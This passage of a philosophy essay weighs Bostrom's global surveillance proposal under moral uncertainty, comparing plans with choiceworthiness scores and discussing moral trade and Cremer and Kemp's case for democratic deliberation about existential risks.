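In the best case, she would learn in 20 years which view was right. She could use narrow monitoring until then, and then either build the full system or keep the narrow one. The table gives the expected choiceworthiness of each plan, assuming the risks fall evenly over the century.

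| Plan | If the views agree about happiness | If the views agree about suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Full surveillance now | −16.8 | +2.21 |
| Narrow monitoring all century | +1.78 | +1.59 |
| Narrow monitoring for 20 years, then choose | +2.43 | +2.24 |

Waiting is the best plan on both ways of matching the scales, so she doesn't need to choose between them first. But its lead in the right-hand column is tiny, and it disappears if the full system is not running within about 24 years. That leaves about four years for construction after a 20-year wait, and a worldwide system could easily take longer. Moral philosophers are unlikely to settle their oldest disputes during the wait. She is more likely to learn facts, such as whether safeguards hold and how dangerous biology becomes.

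Bostrom objects to waiting because the vulnerability he describes opens suddenly, on the day somebody makes the discovery. It closes only when a defence becomes affordable or the technology is lost, which may never happen. Waiting does little harm before the discovery but could be catastrophic afterwards. A government could shorten the delay in starting surveillance by writing the laws and testing the safeguards in advance, without making anyone wear a tag.

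Ord proposes a larger version of waiting, in which humanity first reduces existential risk to a very low level and then spends a long time thinking about what it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell whether humanity is safe without first deciding which futures count as disasters. Their reply is particularly strong for surveillance, which is supposed to make humanity safe but could itself produce one of those disasters.

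### People who disagree

So far, all the views have belonged to one person. Greaves and Ord suggest that their approach could also apply to a group whose members disagree, but the two situations differ morally. A person does no injustice to a theory by giving it little weight, whereas people who lose out in a group decision can complain that it was unfair. They can also misrepresent their preferences to get a better deal.

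People with different values can also make deals. Ord calls it moral trade when each does something the other cares about more, as when a vegetarian agrees to give to the poor if a donor agrees to give up meat. With surveillance, removing 0.02 points of tyranny risk is worth only 0.04 on total utilitarianism, so total utilitarians might not bother. If the two views value happiness equally, it is worth about 2 on the suffering-focused view, some fifty times as much. Total utilitarians could fund strict limits on narrow monitoring, and suffering-focused people could support the monitoring in return. If the limits removed 0.02 points, narrow monitoring's suffering-focused score, which counts the rescued futures that later become tyrannies, would rise from about −1.3 to +0.8. Each side would have to trust the other to keep its promise and to offer something it would not have done anyway.

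Most people whom surveillance would affect will never take part in such a deal. Cremer and Kemp argue that the public should therefore decide which risks to take. Part of their case is about whose values count, and they cite a survey in which only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. They give Bostrom's proposal as an example of a plan that "some may find appealing and others appalling", and argue that its risks should not be treated as acceptable until people with different moral views have discussed them.

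They also think the public would judge better, citing theoretical work by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers outperforms a more uniform group whose members are individually more accurate. This supports consulting many people about whether safeguards will hold. It gives less support for consulting them about whether tyranny is worse than extinction, because the result concerns people who agree on what would count as a solution.

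They also argue that democracy helps prevent disasters. They cite evidence that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war, and that citizens are often more cautious than their governments. Governments in a crisis, by contrast, tend to adopt emergency powers. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where the executive had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size of the disaster. This finding is a correlation and concerns natural disasters rather than attacks, but it counts against assuming that concentrated power saves lives.

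However, the public cannot be relied on to oppose surveillance. After attackers had destroyed a few cities, a frightened majority could vote to impose the tags on everyone. A vote held in calm times would be better informed, but voters still could not speak for the generations who would live longest with the result.
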